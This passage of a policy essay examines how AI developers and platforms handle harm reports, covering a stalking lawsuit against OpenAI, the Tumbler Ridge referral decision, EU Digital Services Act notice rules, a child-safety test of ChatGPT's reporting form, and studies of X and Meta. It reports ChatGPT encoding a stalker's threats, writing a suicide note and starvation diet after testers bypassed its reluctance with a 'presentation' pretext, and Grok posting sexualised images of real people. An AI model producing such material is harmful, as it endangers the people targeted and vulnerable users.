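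She also alleges that OpenAI did nothing, though she can't be certain, because staff may have looked at the account and decided to leave it open. But OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it was "first informed of the situation", in the words of Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That was 146 days after Doe's notice. The company may have been referring to the man's impending release from custody, which was news that day. Or the people who prepared the statement may not have known about the November emails, in which case OpenAI had still not attached her report to his account.

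Meanwhile, the harassment got worse, according to Doe's declaration. On 31 December the man left a voicemail warning that she was running out of time to walk away "with your legs intact". Later that day he sent her family a message saying she had disappeared, disguised in Base64, a code that makes text look like gibberish. Doe alleges that ChatGPT did the encoding. On 6 January he texted her, "Who is going to kill you?" Police arrested him less than two weeks later, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

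A ban in November would not have stopped the voicemails or the texts, but it would have made the psychological reports much harder to produce, at least until he opened another account or switched to another chatbot. Losing contact with Doe probably mattered more than not banning him. She does not allege that she told OpenAI about the new threats, and after that first reply she had little reason to think that anybody there expected to hear from her. If a specialist had arranged to call her every two weeks, instead of leaving her to chase the company for updates, OpenAI would have learned of the threats by mid-January at the latest.

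A specialist should also talk to the victim before closing a stalker's account. A stalker who loses access the day after his victim complains can easily guess who reported him. Doe had asked for a ban and had presumably accepted that risk, but another victim might want to stay with relatives or get a protective order first.

### The restraining order

A criminal court found the man incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. The state took too long to transfer him there from jail, so on 8 April 2026 the court ordered his release. Doe's lawyers contacted OpenAI the same day. In *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), they asked the judge to make the company do five things:

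- block the man's access to ChatGPT and other OpenAI products
- make sure he had not created new accounts
- tell Doe if he tried to come back
- warn other potential victims named in his chats, and the police, if OpenAI had reason to think he was a threat
- preserve his chat logs and give them to Doe

OpenAI had already agreed to suspend his accounts and take steps against new ones. It made no commitment to warn anyone.

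On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts only until a fuller hearing. It kept the account blocked until 6 May and required OpenAI to give the chat logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April, as Bloomberg Government reported. The order did not decide whether OpenAI was liable. The press does not seem to have reported the outcome of the May hearing or any later ruling. After the man's release, one of Doe's lawyers said that he had threatened her again and that OpenAI could provide information about his plans if it cooperated, according to Futurism's *Stalker's Best Friend*.

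OpenAI objected to the order on free-speech grounds. Its lawyers cited *Packingham v. North Carolina*, a 2017 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. They argued that barring a man from using ChatGPT for any purpose would be too broad in the same way. Volokh takes this argument seriously, especially because the man was not a party to the case and could not speak for himself. But he also notes that the First Amendment restrains government, so it would not stop OpenAI from choosing to cut the man off. The objection was therefore no reason to leave the account open in November. If anything, it is a reason for developers to handle such reports themselves, because they can let the user appeal and can choose something milder than a total ban.

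### Tumbler Ridge

Doe had already gone to the police herself. But in some cases nobody outside the company knows about the danger, so the company alone decides whether anyone else finds out.

In February 2026 Jesse VanRootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after an automated system flagged it and people reviewed it. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) reports that employees debated whether to tell the Canadian police, and that the company's leaders decided the conversations did not meet the threshold for doing so.

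O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. Staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The company had since consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement and made its criteria more flexible, to allow for a user who never discusses the "target, means, and timing" of an attack but may still be about to commit one. O'Leary wrote that staff would refer the June account to the police if they discovered it under the new criteria.

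The change makes sense, since someone can be dangerous without typing out a complete plan. The letter doesn't include the number of extra referrals or how many of them turned out to be needed, so it's hard to judge how large the change was. One terrible case, seen in hindsight, isn't enough to decide where the threshold should be.

The date of the change matters too. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in the experts "several months ago", and the company did not answer when reporters asked when the new criteria took effect, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. If they took effect before February, then OpenAI had a rule that would have sent this case to the police while the case remained closed under the old one. O'Leary's wording suggests that nobody had gone back to check old cases. A company that lowers its threshold should apply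 the new one to everybody it has recently banned for violence. This is much less work than searching all conversations, and these are the users its own staff found most worrying.

The ban did not keep VanRootselaar off ChatGPT either. After police named her, OpenAI found she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning offenders had missed. It gave that account to the police and promised to improve the system.

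### What the law requires

The Government of Canada (2026) introduced a bill on social media and chatbots on 10 June. The bill would create a Digital Safety Act and a commission to enforce it (Torys, *Bill C-34*, 2026). As introduced, it would require companies to report the criteria and processes they use for notifying the police about dangerous users (JURIST, *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots*, 2026). Companies whose chatbots can mimic human relationships would also need protocols for intervening in a crisis (The Logic).

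The bill does not set the threshold itself. British Columbia had wanted a requirement to report violent content to the police. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained that the bill lacked one in Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). JURIST notes that it is uncertain whether OpenAI had any duty to report under existing Canadian law, and lawsuits over the shooting may decide the question.

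The best-known American rule on warning others applies to therapists. In 1969 a patient killed Tatiana Tarasoff, a student in California, after telling a university psychologist that he intended to. The psychologist had alerted the campus police, who detained the man briefly and let him go, but nobody warned Tarasoff. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, which may require more than telling the police.

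This duty comes from the relationship between therapist and patient, and a chatbot company could reasonably answer that it has no such relationship with hundreds of millions of users. Doe's lawyers rely mainly on a broader California rule against exposing people to unreasonable risk from another person's foreseeable conduct. They argue that OpenAI broke this rule when it restored the account and ignored her notice.

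OpenAI is contesting a duty to warn in another case, brought in a Florida federal court by a widow over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she also disputes its free-speech defence. OpenAI's argument that it could not have known is much weaker when the victim has written to the company and named the man.

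### The case against more referrals

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Canadian law professor Michael Geist opposes lower thresholds for reporting users to the police. He argues that making companies answerable for reporting what people type in private would push them to watch their users more closely, and that people who had done nothing could face police investigations "or worse". The same standard would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents, and so to almost everything anyone writes. He would rather make companies publish their criteria and report each year how many users they refer.

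Those figures would be useful because the existing ones cover only requests from authorities and leave out the cases that OpenAI took to the police on its own initiative. OpenAI reports that it received ten emergency requests for user data between July and December 2025 and disclosed data in one case.

Some arithmetic illustrates Geist's worry. Suppose a police visit that prevents an attack does 100 times as much good as a needless visit does harm. Sending the police is then worthwhile whenever the chance of preventing an attack is above about 1% (1 in 101). But 99 in 100 users just above that threshold would get a visit that prevented nothing. If needless visits are ten times as harmful as that, the threshold rises to about 9% (1 in 11). These ratios are invented, and people will disagree about them. Still, almost any threshold low enough to catch rare attackers will send officers to many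 people who were never going to hurt anyone.

Some of those people will be in crisis, and a police visit can be dangerous for them. In 2020 a police officer in New Brunswick shot and killed 26-year-old Chantel Moore during a wellness check. Users who expect a chatbot to call the police may also stop telling it about frightening thoughts, and then it can't steer them towards help.

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, draws the opposite conclusion from Tumbler Ridge. He told reporters that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", particularly when they suffer no consequences for missing them, and called for one national minimum. He has a point about incentives, since a company that refers nobody avoids the work and the bad publicity. However, a national minimum would not reduce needless visits unless governments also changed who makes them. A mental health team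 can do less harm than armed officers, which would justify a lower threshold by the arithmetic above.

Geist's objection applies most strongly to searching everybody's conversations. It is much weaker when someone like Doe reports a user, because staff then open one account at the request of a person who says its owner is harming her. Companies that want to protect their users' privacy should therefore want harm reports to work well, since the alternative is more automated searching.

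### Malicious reports

Some reports will be lies. An angry man could accuse his ex-wife of planning a shooting so that OpenAI closes her account or armed police are sent to her home, which is known as swatting. He could also report her just to find out whether she uses ChatGPT.

In Doe's case, OpenAI had accusations from both sides. Before she wrote to the company, the man had sent it his ChatGPT report on her, as a record of "the greatest relational abuse" he had ever suffered. The report had numbered scores and the tone of an expert assessment, so it might have impressed a hurried reader more than her plain email. Chatbots let people produce long, official-looking accusations with almost no effort, so reviewers should not give a report more weight because it is polished.

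The company's own records are a much better guide. Doe had said that a particular account was producing false psychological reports about her, and staff could have checked this by opening the account. The man's complaint was about her behavior in their relationship, which OpenAI had no part in and could not check. Staff can also detect forged screenshots by comparing them with the logs. Logs won't settle every case, since a user may be writing a crime novel, but they usually show whether the reporter has described the conversations truthfully.

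Staff can also limit the damage a liar can do by taking the least harmful steps first. Preserving data and having a specialist review the user's account do very little harm to an innocent user. A temporary restriction does more, but staff can lift it. They should check the logs before requesting a police visit, which can't be undone. If the reporter describes a danger that is minutes away, staff should call the police at once and tell them which parts of the report are unverified. The accused user should be able to appeal without learning who complained. Only people who knowingly lie should face penalties for false reports, because frightened relatives will often be honestly mistaken.

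### What a reporter can be told

OpenAI told Doe that privacy prevented it from discussing action against a particular user. Privacy is a good reason to withhold the man's conversations, but not the outcome of her own complaint. The table below shows one way to decide what to disclose and what to withhold.

| Information | Who should get it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Case number, a named contact and the date of the next reply | Every reporter | It concerns only the report |
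| Whether the reported conduct broke the rules, and what the company did about it | A reporter who has shown that she is the target | It reveals a little about the user, but she needs it to protect herself or appeal |
| Whether the company has preserved the records, and how police can request them | The same | Investigators can get the evidence without her seeing it |
| A warning that she may be in danger | Anyone whom a user credibly threatens, whether or not she has reported anything | Her safety outweighs his privacy, and the warning need not quote him |
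| The conversations, the user's location or health, and the names of other targets | Police or a court, through legal channels | They are private, and some of them concern other victims |

The ex-husband trying to get information would receive only a case number, a contact and a date. It need not be hard for a victim to prove that she is the target. Doe could have replied from the email address where the man kept sending copies, or sent in one of the reports that named her.

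Companies often struggle to warn a target because they have only a first name from a chat log. When the target is the reporter, they already have her email address. Within a few days of her notice, OpenAI could have told Doe that a specialist had read it, whether the reports about her broke its rules, and whether it had closed the man's account. It could have given her a reference number to give the detective on her case and the name of someone to write to if the man contacted her again. If OpenAI had decided to leave his account open, she could have appealed, and when the threats came in December she would have known where to send them.

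## EU rules on notices of illegal content, and a test of ChatGPT's reporting form

Doe had no clear legal right to hear what OpenAI had decided about her notice. People in the European Union who report illegal material to an online service often have that right under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA. The law's notice and action procedure lets anyone tell a service about content they believe is illegal, and requires the service to send them its decision. OpenAI uses its web form to meet this duty.

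A company's duties depend on the service it provides. A *hosting service*, such as a file-storage site, stores information that users provide, at their request. An *online platform*, such as Facebook, is a hosting service that also spreads users' information to the public. Articles 16 to 18 apply to all hosting services, and Articles 20 to 23 only to online platforms. Small firms, which in EU terms have fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in yearly turnover or assets, are exempt from the platform rules unless they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU. A companion app company with a dozen employees and several million users could therefore be exempt from the rules on appeals.

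### One notice from start to finish

Suppose the teacher lives in Cork, and the former pupil who made fake pictures of her now publishes a custom version of ChatGPT that pretends to be her, gives out her home address and invites strangers to visit. OpenAI calls these custom chatbots GPTs and lists them in a public catalogue, so this one has a web address and other ChatGPT users can open it.

Under Article 16, her notice should contain four things: an explanation of why she thinks the chatbot is illegal, its exact location, her name and email address, and a statement that she honestly believes the notice is accurate and complete. People who report child sexual abuse may leave out their names. The location requirement probably explains why OpenAI's form asks for web addresses, but the article also allows other identifying details where a web address is not enough. It doesn't require her to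 cite a particular law.

If a woman reports that ChatGPT is giving out her address, OpenAI must confirm receipt and then tell her its decision and how she can contest it. It must send both messages "without undue delay", and the second must disclose any use of software to process the notice or decide on it. The rules set no deadline in days. However, a recital, which guides courts but isn't itself a rule, suggests that hosts act without delay on threats to life or safety. Giving out her address should qualify as such a threat.

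A good notice also puts the company at legal risk. Hosting services are normally not liable for what users store with them, but under Article 6 they lose this protection if they know of illegal content and don't act quickly. A notice counts as knowledge if a careful company could see the illegality without detailed legal research. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to read the teacher's notice and act on it. It has less reason to reply to her, because failing to reply wouldn't remove the protection, although a regulator could still fine it.

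If OpenAI takes the chatbot down, Article 17 entitles the former pupil to a statement of reasons. The statement must cover what the company did, the facts and the rule it relied on, any use of software in the decision, and how he can appeal. The teacher's decision notice doesn't have to give reasons at this stage, so he may get a fuller explanation than she does. OpenAI may tell him who she is only where this is "strictly necessary", though he could probably guess.

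If OpenAI leaves the chatbot up, Article 20 gives her at least six months to complain, free of charge. OpenAI must then send her a reasoned decision made under the supervision of qualified staff, not by a program alone. The original notice can be decided by a program alone if the company discloses this. This saves reviewers' time, but perhaps nobody will read a report until after a program has rejected it.

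She can also take the dispute to an outside body under Article 21. National regulators certify these bodies, which must be expert and independent of the platforms. She doesn't have to complain to the company first, according to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*. The body charges her little or nothing and normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. If she wins, the platform pays the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. If she loses, she owes the platform nothing unless she clearly acted in bad faith. However, the decisions are not binding, according to *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies*, a guide by the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

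People who take platforms to out-of-court dispute bodies often win. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to the European Commission, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Appeals Centre Europe, in Dublin, ruled against the platform in more than three-quarters of roughly its first 1,500 decisions. That share includes default decisions, made because the platform had not supplied the disputed content, which suggests that platforms don't always cooperate. People also tend to bring disputes they expect to win, so neither figure measures how often platforms make mistakes in general. Article 24 requires each platform to publish the share of these bodies' decisions it has carried out, so the evidence on compliance comes mainly from the companies themselves.

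Outside bodies are better suited to disputes about deleted posts than to emergencies. A correct ruling in three months is little help to the teacher if strangers are turning up at her door now.

Article 22 requires platforms to give priority to notices from trusted flaggers, organisations that a national regulator has recognised for their expertise, independence and accuracy. A women's helpline with this status could probably get a quicker decision by submitting the teacher's notice itself. Regulators can suspend a flagger that sends many poor notices, which gives flaggers a reason to check them first. AI developers could similarly give suicide-prevention charities a direct reporting channel. But ranking reports by sender is crude, because an urgent message from a mother who has never reported anything before stays in the ordinary queue.

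Article 23 requires platforms to warn and then suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. They must also stop processing notices, for a reasonable time, from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. Anthropic's policy on unfounded notices closely resembles this second rule. Before suspending anyone, the platform must consider how many of the person's notices were unfounded, what share of the total they made up, how serious the misuse was and, if it can tell, what the person intended. A frightened relative who writes five times about one real danger should therefore not be suspended. Unfortunately, the rule also doesn't apply to someone who files a single malicious report, because it covers only frequent misuse.

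### Whether a private answer is hosted content

The teacher's case is easy because her former pupil made the chatbot and published it. Brooks's case is harder because he was complaining about what ChatGPT had written to him in private. The DSA defines hosting as storing information "provided by" a user, and the model wrote those answers, although Brooks had asked for them.

Some legal scholars have argued since 2023 that the definition doesn't fit chatbots for this reason. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, want the DSA to cover ChatGPT, but they concede that its answers are not hosted content. They argue instead that users implicitly ask OpenAI to store their prompts, because users can reopen and continue old conversations. The argument is reasonable but stretches the word "request", because hardly anybody types a question in order to have it stored. Custom GPTs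 fit the definition much more clearly, because their makers deliberately upload instructions and files for other people to use.

Under the definition, the user must have provided the information as well as requested its storage. A saved answer is arguably stored in the user's account at the user's request, but treating that as enough would leave the first requirement with almost no meaning.

Conversations that users share through a link are harder to classify. The user has asked OpenAI to store the whole exchange and show it to others, so it looks like hosted content. But Lorente and Gardhouse don't think sharing makes ChatGPT an online platform, because people can't browse or search the shared conversations. The table shows how the rules probably apply to each kind of material.

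| What somebody reports | Notice and reasons (Articles 16 and 17) | Appeals, trusted flaggers and misuse (Articles 20 to 23) |
|---|---|---|
| A public custom GPT | Yes | Yes |
| A conversation shared by link | Probably | Probably not |
| A user's private prompt or upload | Arguably | No |
| ChatGPT's private answer | Probably not | No |

If an answer isn't hosted content because the company's own model wrote it, the company can't claim the hosting exemption from liability for it either. A recital expressly excludes information that comes from the provider itself from that exemption. Someone like Brooks may therefore have no right to a decision but face one fewer obstacle in court.

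Even if a court treated ChatGPT's answers as hosted content, Article 16 covers only illegal content. The definition of illegal content is broad and includes online stalking and sharing private images without consent. But it isn't illegal to tell a man that he has invented a tractor beam, and an answer that gives a wrong insulin dose may lead to a lawsuit even if the text itself is lawful. At best, Brooks would have received a prompt decision that he had reported nothing illegal.

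Article 18 of the DSA could matter a great deal in cases like Tumbler Ridge. A hosting service must promptly tell the authorities if it becomes aware of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, even one that is only "likely to take place". OpenAI runs a hosting service at least for custom GPTs, but each DSA rule applies only to the part of a business that it covers, so it's unclear whether this duty extends to private chats. If it does, "suspicion" is a considerably lower threshold than the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI's staff looked for in the Tumbler Ridge case.

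### What the search engine designation adds

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to be given that status (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold of 45 million. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts partly by searching the web (PPC Land, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*).

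The designation also requires OpenAI to assess the systemic risks of its service every year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It must take reasonable steps to reduce them, pay for an independent yearly audit and give vetted researchers access to data. The risks include serious harm to physical and mental well-being, which is broad enough to cover delusions and dangerous medical advice even where nothing illegal has happened. These duties start four months after the Commission notified OpenAI. PPC Land gives the deadline as the end of December 2026, and the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) gives it as January 2027, so the duties did not yet apply in early December.

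None of this obliges OpenAI to answer a harm report. Articles 16 to 23 apply to hosting services and online platforms, and the DSA doesn't make clear whether search engines count as either. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that search engines are hosting services because they store queries to personalise results, but they acknowledge that scholars disagree. The designation doesn't create the notice duties, though OpenAI already owed them before August if Lorente and Gardhouse are right. A person filling in the form on 1 September therefore had the same rights as the day before.

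The designation may still improve reporting indirectly. Article 35 lists measures a company might take to reduce risk, including handling notices faster and better, and offering tools that help children signal abuse or get support. The Commission could press OpenAI on these if it found the company's own measures inadequate, but a child whose report went unanswered could not demand them herself.

It's also unsettled how much of ChatGPT the new duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the chatbot often replies without searching the web. They think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI also has to assess. The Commission took a narrower approach when it designated WhatsApp in January 2026, covering the app's public channels but not its messaging service, according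 to Reuters. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT uses search for 46% of queries. Counting only search would be strange, because the risk assessment would cover a dangerous answer about insulin if ChatGPT had searched the web but not the same answer if it hadn't.

Enforcement is also unlikely to be quick. According to PPC Land, the Commission fined the shopping site Temu about two years after designating it, and Germany's regulator acted on 1.3% of the complaints it received in its first year. Many of those complaints may have been weak or outside the regulator's powers.

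### Twenty reports from a 13-year-old's account

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested OpenAI's form in September 2025. Its researchers opened a ChatGPT account posing as Mimi, a 13-year-old girl from Dublin, and used a VPN to appear to be in Ireland. They kept the default settings, except that they stopped OpenAI from using the conversations for training. On 16 September they had two conversations with GPT-5, one about self-harm and suicide and the other about eating disorders. In some cases they overcame the chatbot's reluctance by adding that the material was for a presentation.

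ChatGPT wrote a fictional goodbye note from Mimi to her parents. It also gave a five-day plan for eating about 500 calories a day, with a warning that this was unsafe without medical supervision.

The next day the researchers reported the 20 most harmful answers one at a time, choosing "Violence and self-harm" as the reason. They then watched Mimi's inbox for two weeks. Only one email arrived, on 24 September, seven days after the reports. They counted it as a response although it did not identify which report it was about, address the harmful content or explain what Mimi could do next. It was an acknowledgement at best, so none of the 20 reports got a substantive reply. The Center's account includes no other comment from OpenAI.

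One response to 20 reports is a rate of 5%, but the sample is so small that true rates from roughly 0.1% to 25% fit the result reasonably well (the 95% confidence interval). If OpenAI really answered a quarter of such reports, testers would get one response or none only about 2.4% of the time (0.75²⁰ + 20 × 0.25 × 0.75¹⁹). If it answered half, they would get a result this poor about once in 50,000 tests. The test is therefore much better at ruling out a high response rate than at measuring how low the rate is. None of the 20 reports received a substantive reply, which gives an interval of 0% to about 17% for the rate of substantive replies.

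All of these figures assume that each report's chance of an answer was independent of the others, which is doubtful because the 20 reports came from one person on one day and concerned two conversations. OpenAI might have merged them into a single case and answered once, which would also explain why the email didn't identify a report. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of reports, n, by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how closely the outcomes are linked, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With a ρ of 0.5, the 20 reports would carry about as much information as two independent ones. The test would then show that OpenAI handled one child's reports badly, but would reveal very little about its usual response rate. Two hundred unrelated reports with ten answers would give a much narrower interval, from about 2% to 9%.

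Merging the reports would not excuse the outcome, though. The merged case should have gone to the top of the queue, because when a 13-year-old sends 20 reports about suicide and starvation in one day, somebody should check on her, whatever ChatGPT wrote.

The researchers could not see how OpenAI handled the reports. Staff may have read them and passed them to engineers without replying, or replied after the two weeks were up. The test is more than a year old, and OpenAI may have changed how it handles the form. The Center campaigns for stricter rules, so it had an interest in the result, and its findings appeared while the Commission was deciding whether to designate ChatGPT (Brandstätter, 2025, *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*). These points don't make it likely that the researchers received more emails than they reported, but they are a good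 reason for someone else to repeat the test.

It isn't clear that OpenAI broke the law. Article 16 entitled Mimi to 20 confirmations of receipt and 20 decisions if the answers were hosted and illegal, and probably to nothing if they were not. The Center seems to recognise this uncertainty. In slides on its work from May 2026, Kaun (2026) recommends that the EU clarify that the DSA applies to all chatbots and add them as a separate category when it reviews the law in 2027. A 13-year-old can hardly be expected to know that a goodbye note written in her name might be harmful without being illegal, and the form accepted her reports under a heading for self-harm.

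Mimi could have tried OpenAI's support chatbot or phone line instead. Article 12 requires companies to offer a means of contact that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. OpenAI's phone line has a North American freephone number, which may not be free, or even work, from Dublin. Arguably, the company meets the requirement only if a person answers the phone or can take over from the chatbot.

### What OpenAI's own figures measure

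Article 15 requires OpenAI to publish yearly figures on the notices it receives, including the number by type of alleged illegality, the action taken, the number processed automatically and the median time to action. OpenAI publishes the counts in a spreadsheet, and its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read them. The figures cover ChatGPT, its search function, custom GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora. The letter also reports that EU governments sent OpenAI no orders under the DSA in 2025.

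The reported response times can be misleading. For a broad category such as the protection of minors, OpenAI calculates the median time for each subcategory and then takes the median of those medians, without weighting them by the number of reports. Suppose, in a hypothetical category, one subcategory had 900 notices and a median of 100 hours, and two others had five notices each, with medians of one hour and two hours. OpenAI would report two hours for the whole category, although 900 of the 910 notices were in the subcategory with the 100-hour median. A reported time of "0 hours" means half an hour or less. For a report about suicide, that could mean that staff responded quickly or that a program closed the case without anyone reading it, so the number of automatically processed notices matters as much as the time.

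OpenAI closes a report without further action if the content breaks neither the law nor its terms. In its report for 2024, OpenAI lists what it may do after a violation, such as closing an account, disabling a shared link, blocking a search result or restricting a custom GPT. None of these actions suits Mimi's reports. Closing her account would punish her, and there was no link to disable. A reviewer with only these options might close her reports without action even after agreeing that ChatGPT should never have given those answers. The list covers content moderation, and OpenAI may well fix its models through other channels, but a reviewer needs a way to send reports to those channels.

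The figures that Article 15 requires also don't show whether a company replied to the people who sent notices. A company that acted on every notice within an hour would have good figures even if it told only 5% of the senders what it had decided. OpenAI's figures therefore can't confirm or refute the Center's result.

Independent auditors check whether companies reply to people who send notices. KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* compared the 2024/2025 audits of very large services and found that Article 16(5), the duty to tell people the decision and how to contest it, had the most negative opinions of any rule. Auditors gave a negative opinion on it in 43% of the reports and a positive one with comments in another 19%. Large companies evidently often fail to tell reporters the outcome, including many companies with far more experience of notices than OpenAI. OpenAI will also be audited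 every year as a result of the designation. If the auditors accept that Article 16 applies to its form, they could take a random sample of a few hundred notices from the company's files and count how many senders received a decision.

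## How online platforms respond to reports of intimate images and scams

Counting how many people got an answer doesn't show an auditor why a company acts on some reports and ignores others. Social networks have handled reports for much longer than AI developers have. An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, gives unusually clear evidence of what made that company act.

### Fifty nude pictures on X

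In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used AI to make nude pictures of five women who don't exist, and checked that the faces matched no real person they could find. They posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts, then waited at least ten days to give X a chance to find the posts by itself. Then they posed as the women and reported each of the 50 posts, half through X's form for non-consensual nudity and half through its form for copyright infringement.

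| | Copyright form | Non-consensual nudity form |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Removed within 21 days | 25 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, with a mean of 20.3 | Still online after 21 days |
| Effect on the five accounts that posted | Temporary suspension | None |
| What the reporter must supply | Name, street address, link to the original, legal declaration | Name, official ID |

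X's policy was to immediately and permanently suspend anyone who first posts an intimate image without consent. X did nothing in response to reports filed under that policy, but it acted within about a day on reports filed under copyright law.

The main difference is the legal risk X takes by ignoring a report. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American platform doesn't have to pay damages for its users' copyright infringement if it removes the material promptly after a valid notice. In 2024 no federal law required platforms to remove nude pictures posted without consent, and another law, Section 230, protected them from most lawsuits over what users post. In the experiment, the pictures and the company were the same and the accounts were nearly identical, so X can't claim that it was unable to delete a picture quickly.

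The result is very unlikely to be luck, even though the 25 removals were more like five decisions, because X deleted all the copies of each woman's picture within minutes of each other. If the route made no difference, five removals and five refusals would divide between the routes this way only about once in 252 tries.

But the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the legal penalty. The copyright notices were longer than the nudity reports, and the reporter had to declare under penalty of perjury that she could act for the owner, so X may have found them more credible. In an early trial, X asked for more information when the researchers sent a short copyright notice. The nudity form also requires official ID, which an invented woman can't have, so X might have rejected those reports as unverified, although it never replied to say so. Each picture had only about eight views, and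 a platform that prioritizes widely seen posts might have acted sooner on a popular one. The study also covers only one company for about four weeks.

Copyright complaints are also a poor substitute for a proper reporting route. The photographer normally owns the copyright, so a woman can file one over a selfie but not over a picture that someone else took or generated. X also sends the complainant's name and street address to the person who posted the picture, which in Doe's case would have meant giving them to her stalker.

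The copyright route was also easy to abuse. X accepted all 25 claims, even though the researchers had invented the claimants' names, jobs and addresses, and American copyright generally doesn't protect pictures made entirely by AI.

### Scam reports at Meta

Outsiders can rarely see what happens to reports inside a company, but in November 2025 Reuters described internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the article. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that Facebook and Instagram users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. Staff hoped to lower that to 75%, which would have meant handling about 25,000 valid reports a week correctly instead of 4,000.

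A hacker took over the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Canadian air force and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam. She filed several reports and asked her friends to do the same, and she estimates that Meta received more than 100. About a month later a former colleague, Mike Lavery, phoned to say that he had lost C$40,000 because he thought he was dealing with her. At least four other colleagues lost money before Meta took the account down. Meta declined to comment on her case. Software should easily be able to flag an account that receives a hundred reports, even if nobody has time to read them.

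Meta's rules also missed obvious scams. Singapore's police sent the company 146 examples, and staff found that only 23% broke its policies. According to an internal presentation, the rest "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Handling those reports faster wouldn't have helped.

The documents suggest that legal penalties change a company's behavior only if they are large enough relative to the revenue at stake. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion over scam ads, but it earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk. A document from November 2024 concluded that this revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to. These findings concern advertising, though, and fraudsters who send messages don't pay Meta to do so, so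 lost revenue can't directly explain the 96%.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view" and denied that the company acts only when forced. He said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. In December he gave a similar figure in response to further criticism, according to Fortune (2025).

A fall in reports is weak evidence of a fall in scams, because people who get no response may stop reporting. Suppose one in ten people who see a scam ad report it, and after a year of being ignored only one in 24 do. Reports would fall by 58% even if the number of scams stayed the same. Meta may have reduced scams, but a better way to check would be for staff to examine a random sample of all ads, reported or not. AI developers should also be careful about treating a fall in complaints as progress, since people eventually stop using a reporting form they don't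 trust.

### Finding the report button

Some people never manage to submit a report. *Available but Not Usable* (2026) tested how teenagers use safety settings on four social media platforms. Their main difficulty with reporting was finding the option. One said, "I don't know how to report the video," and made progress only after the interviewer gave a hint.

*I thought it was my mistake, but it's really the design* (2025) found that blind users face further problems on Facebook and X. Neither platform stated how many screens the reporting process had, so people using screen readers often mistook a page in the middle for the last one and could believe they had sent a report when they hadn't. Labels such as "1 of 5" on X's lists helped, as did a spoken confirmation at the end.

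Companies also cannot assume that the people who lose the most will try hardest to report. *Understanding Human and Interface Design Factors in Canadian Cybercrime Reporting* (2026) found that whether people reported a cybercrime was more closely tied to the time and effort of dealing with it than to the money they lost.

None of this research measures how many more people would report if the reporting button were better. A large developer could measure this cheaply by giving a random half of its users a new design. Suppose 20 users in every million file a valid report of serious harm in a normal week, and the new button raises this to 30. With about four million users in each group, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a week. The developer should count only valid reports, since a more prominent button will also attract complaints about slow answers.

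### Grok's sexualised pictures

In late December 2025, users of X began asking the chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results publicly, often in replies that the woman pictured could see. Musk's companies made Grok and ran X, so they could delete the pictures and stop Grok from making more.

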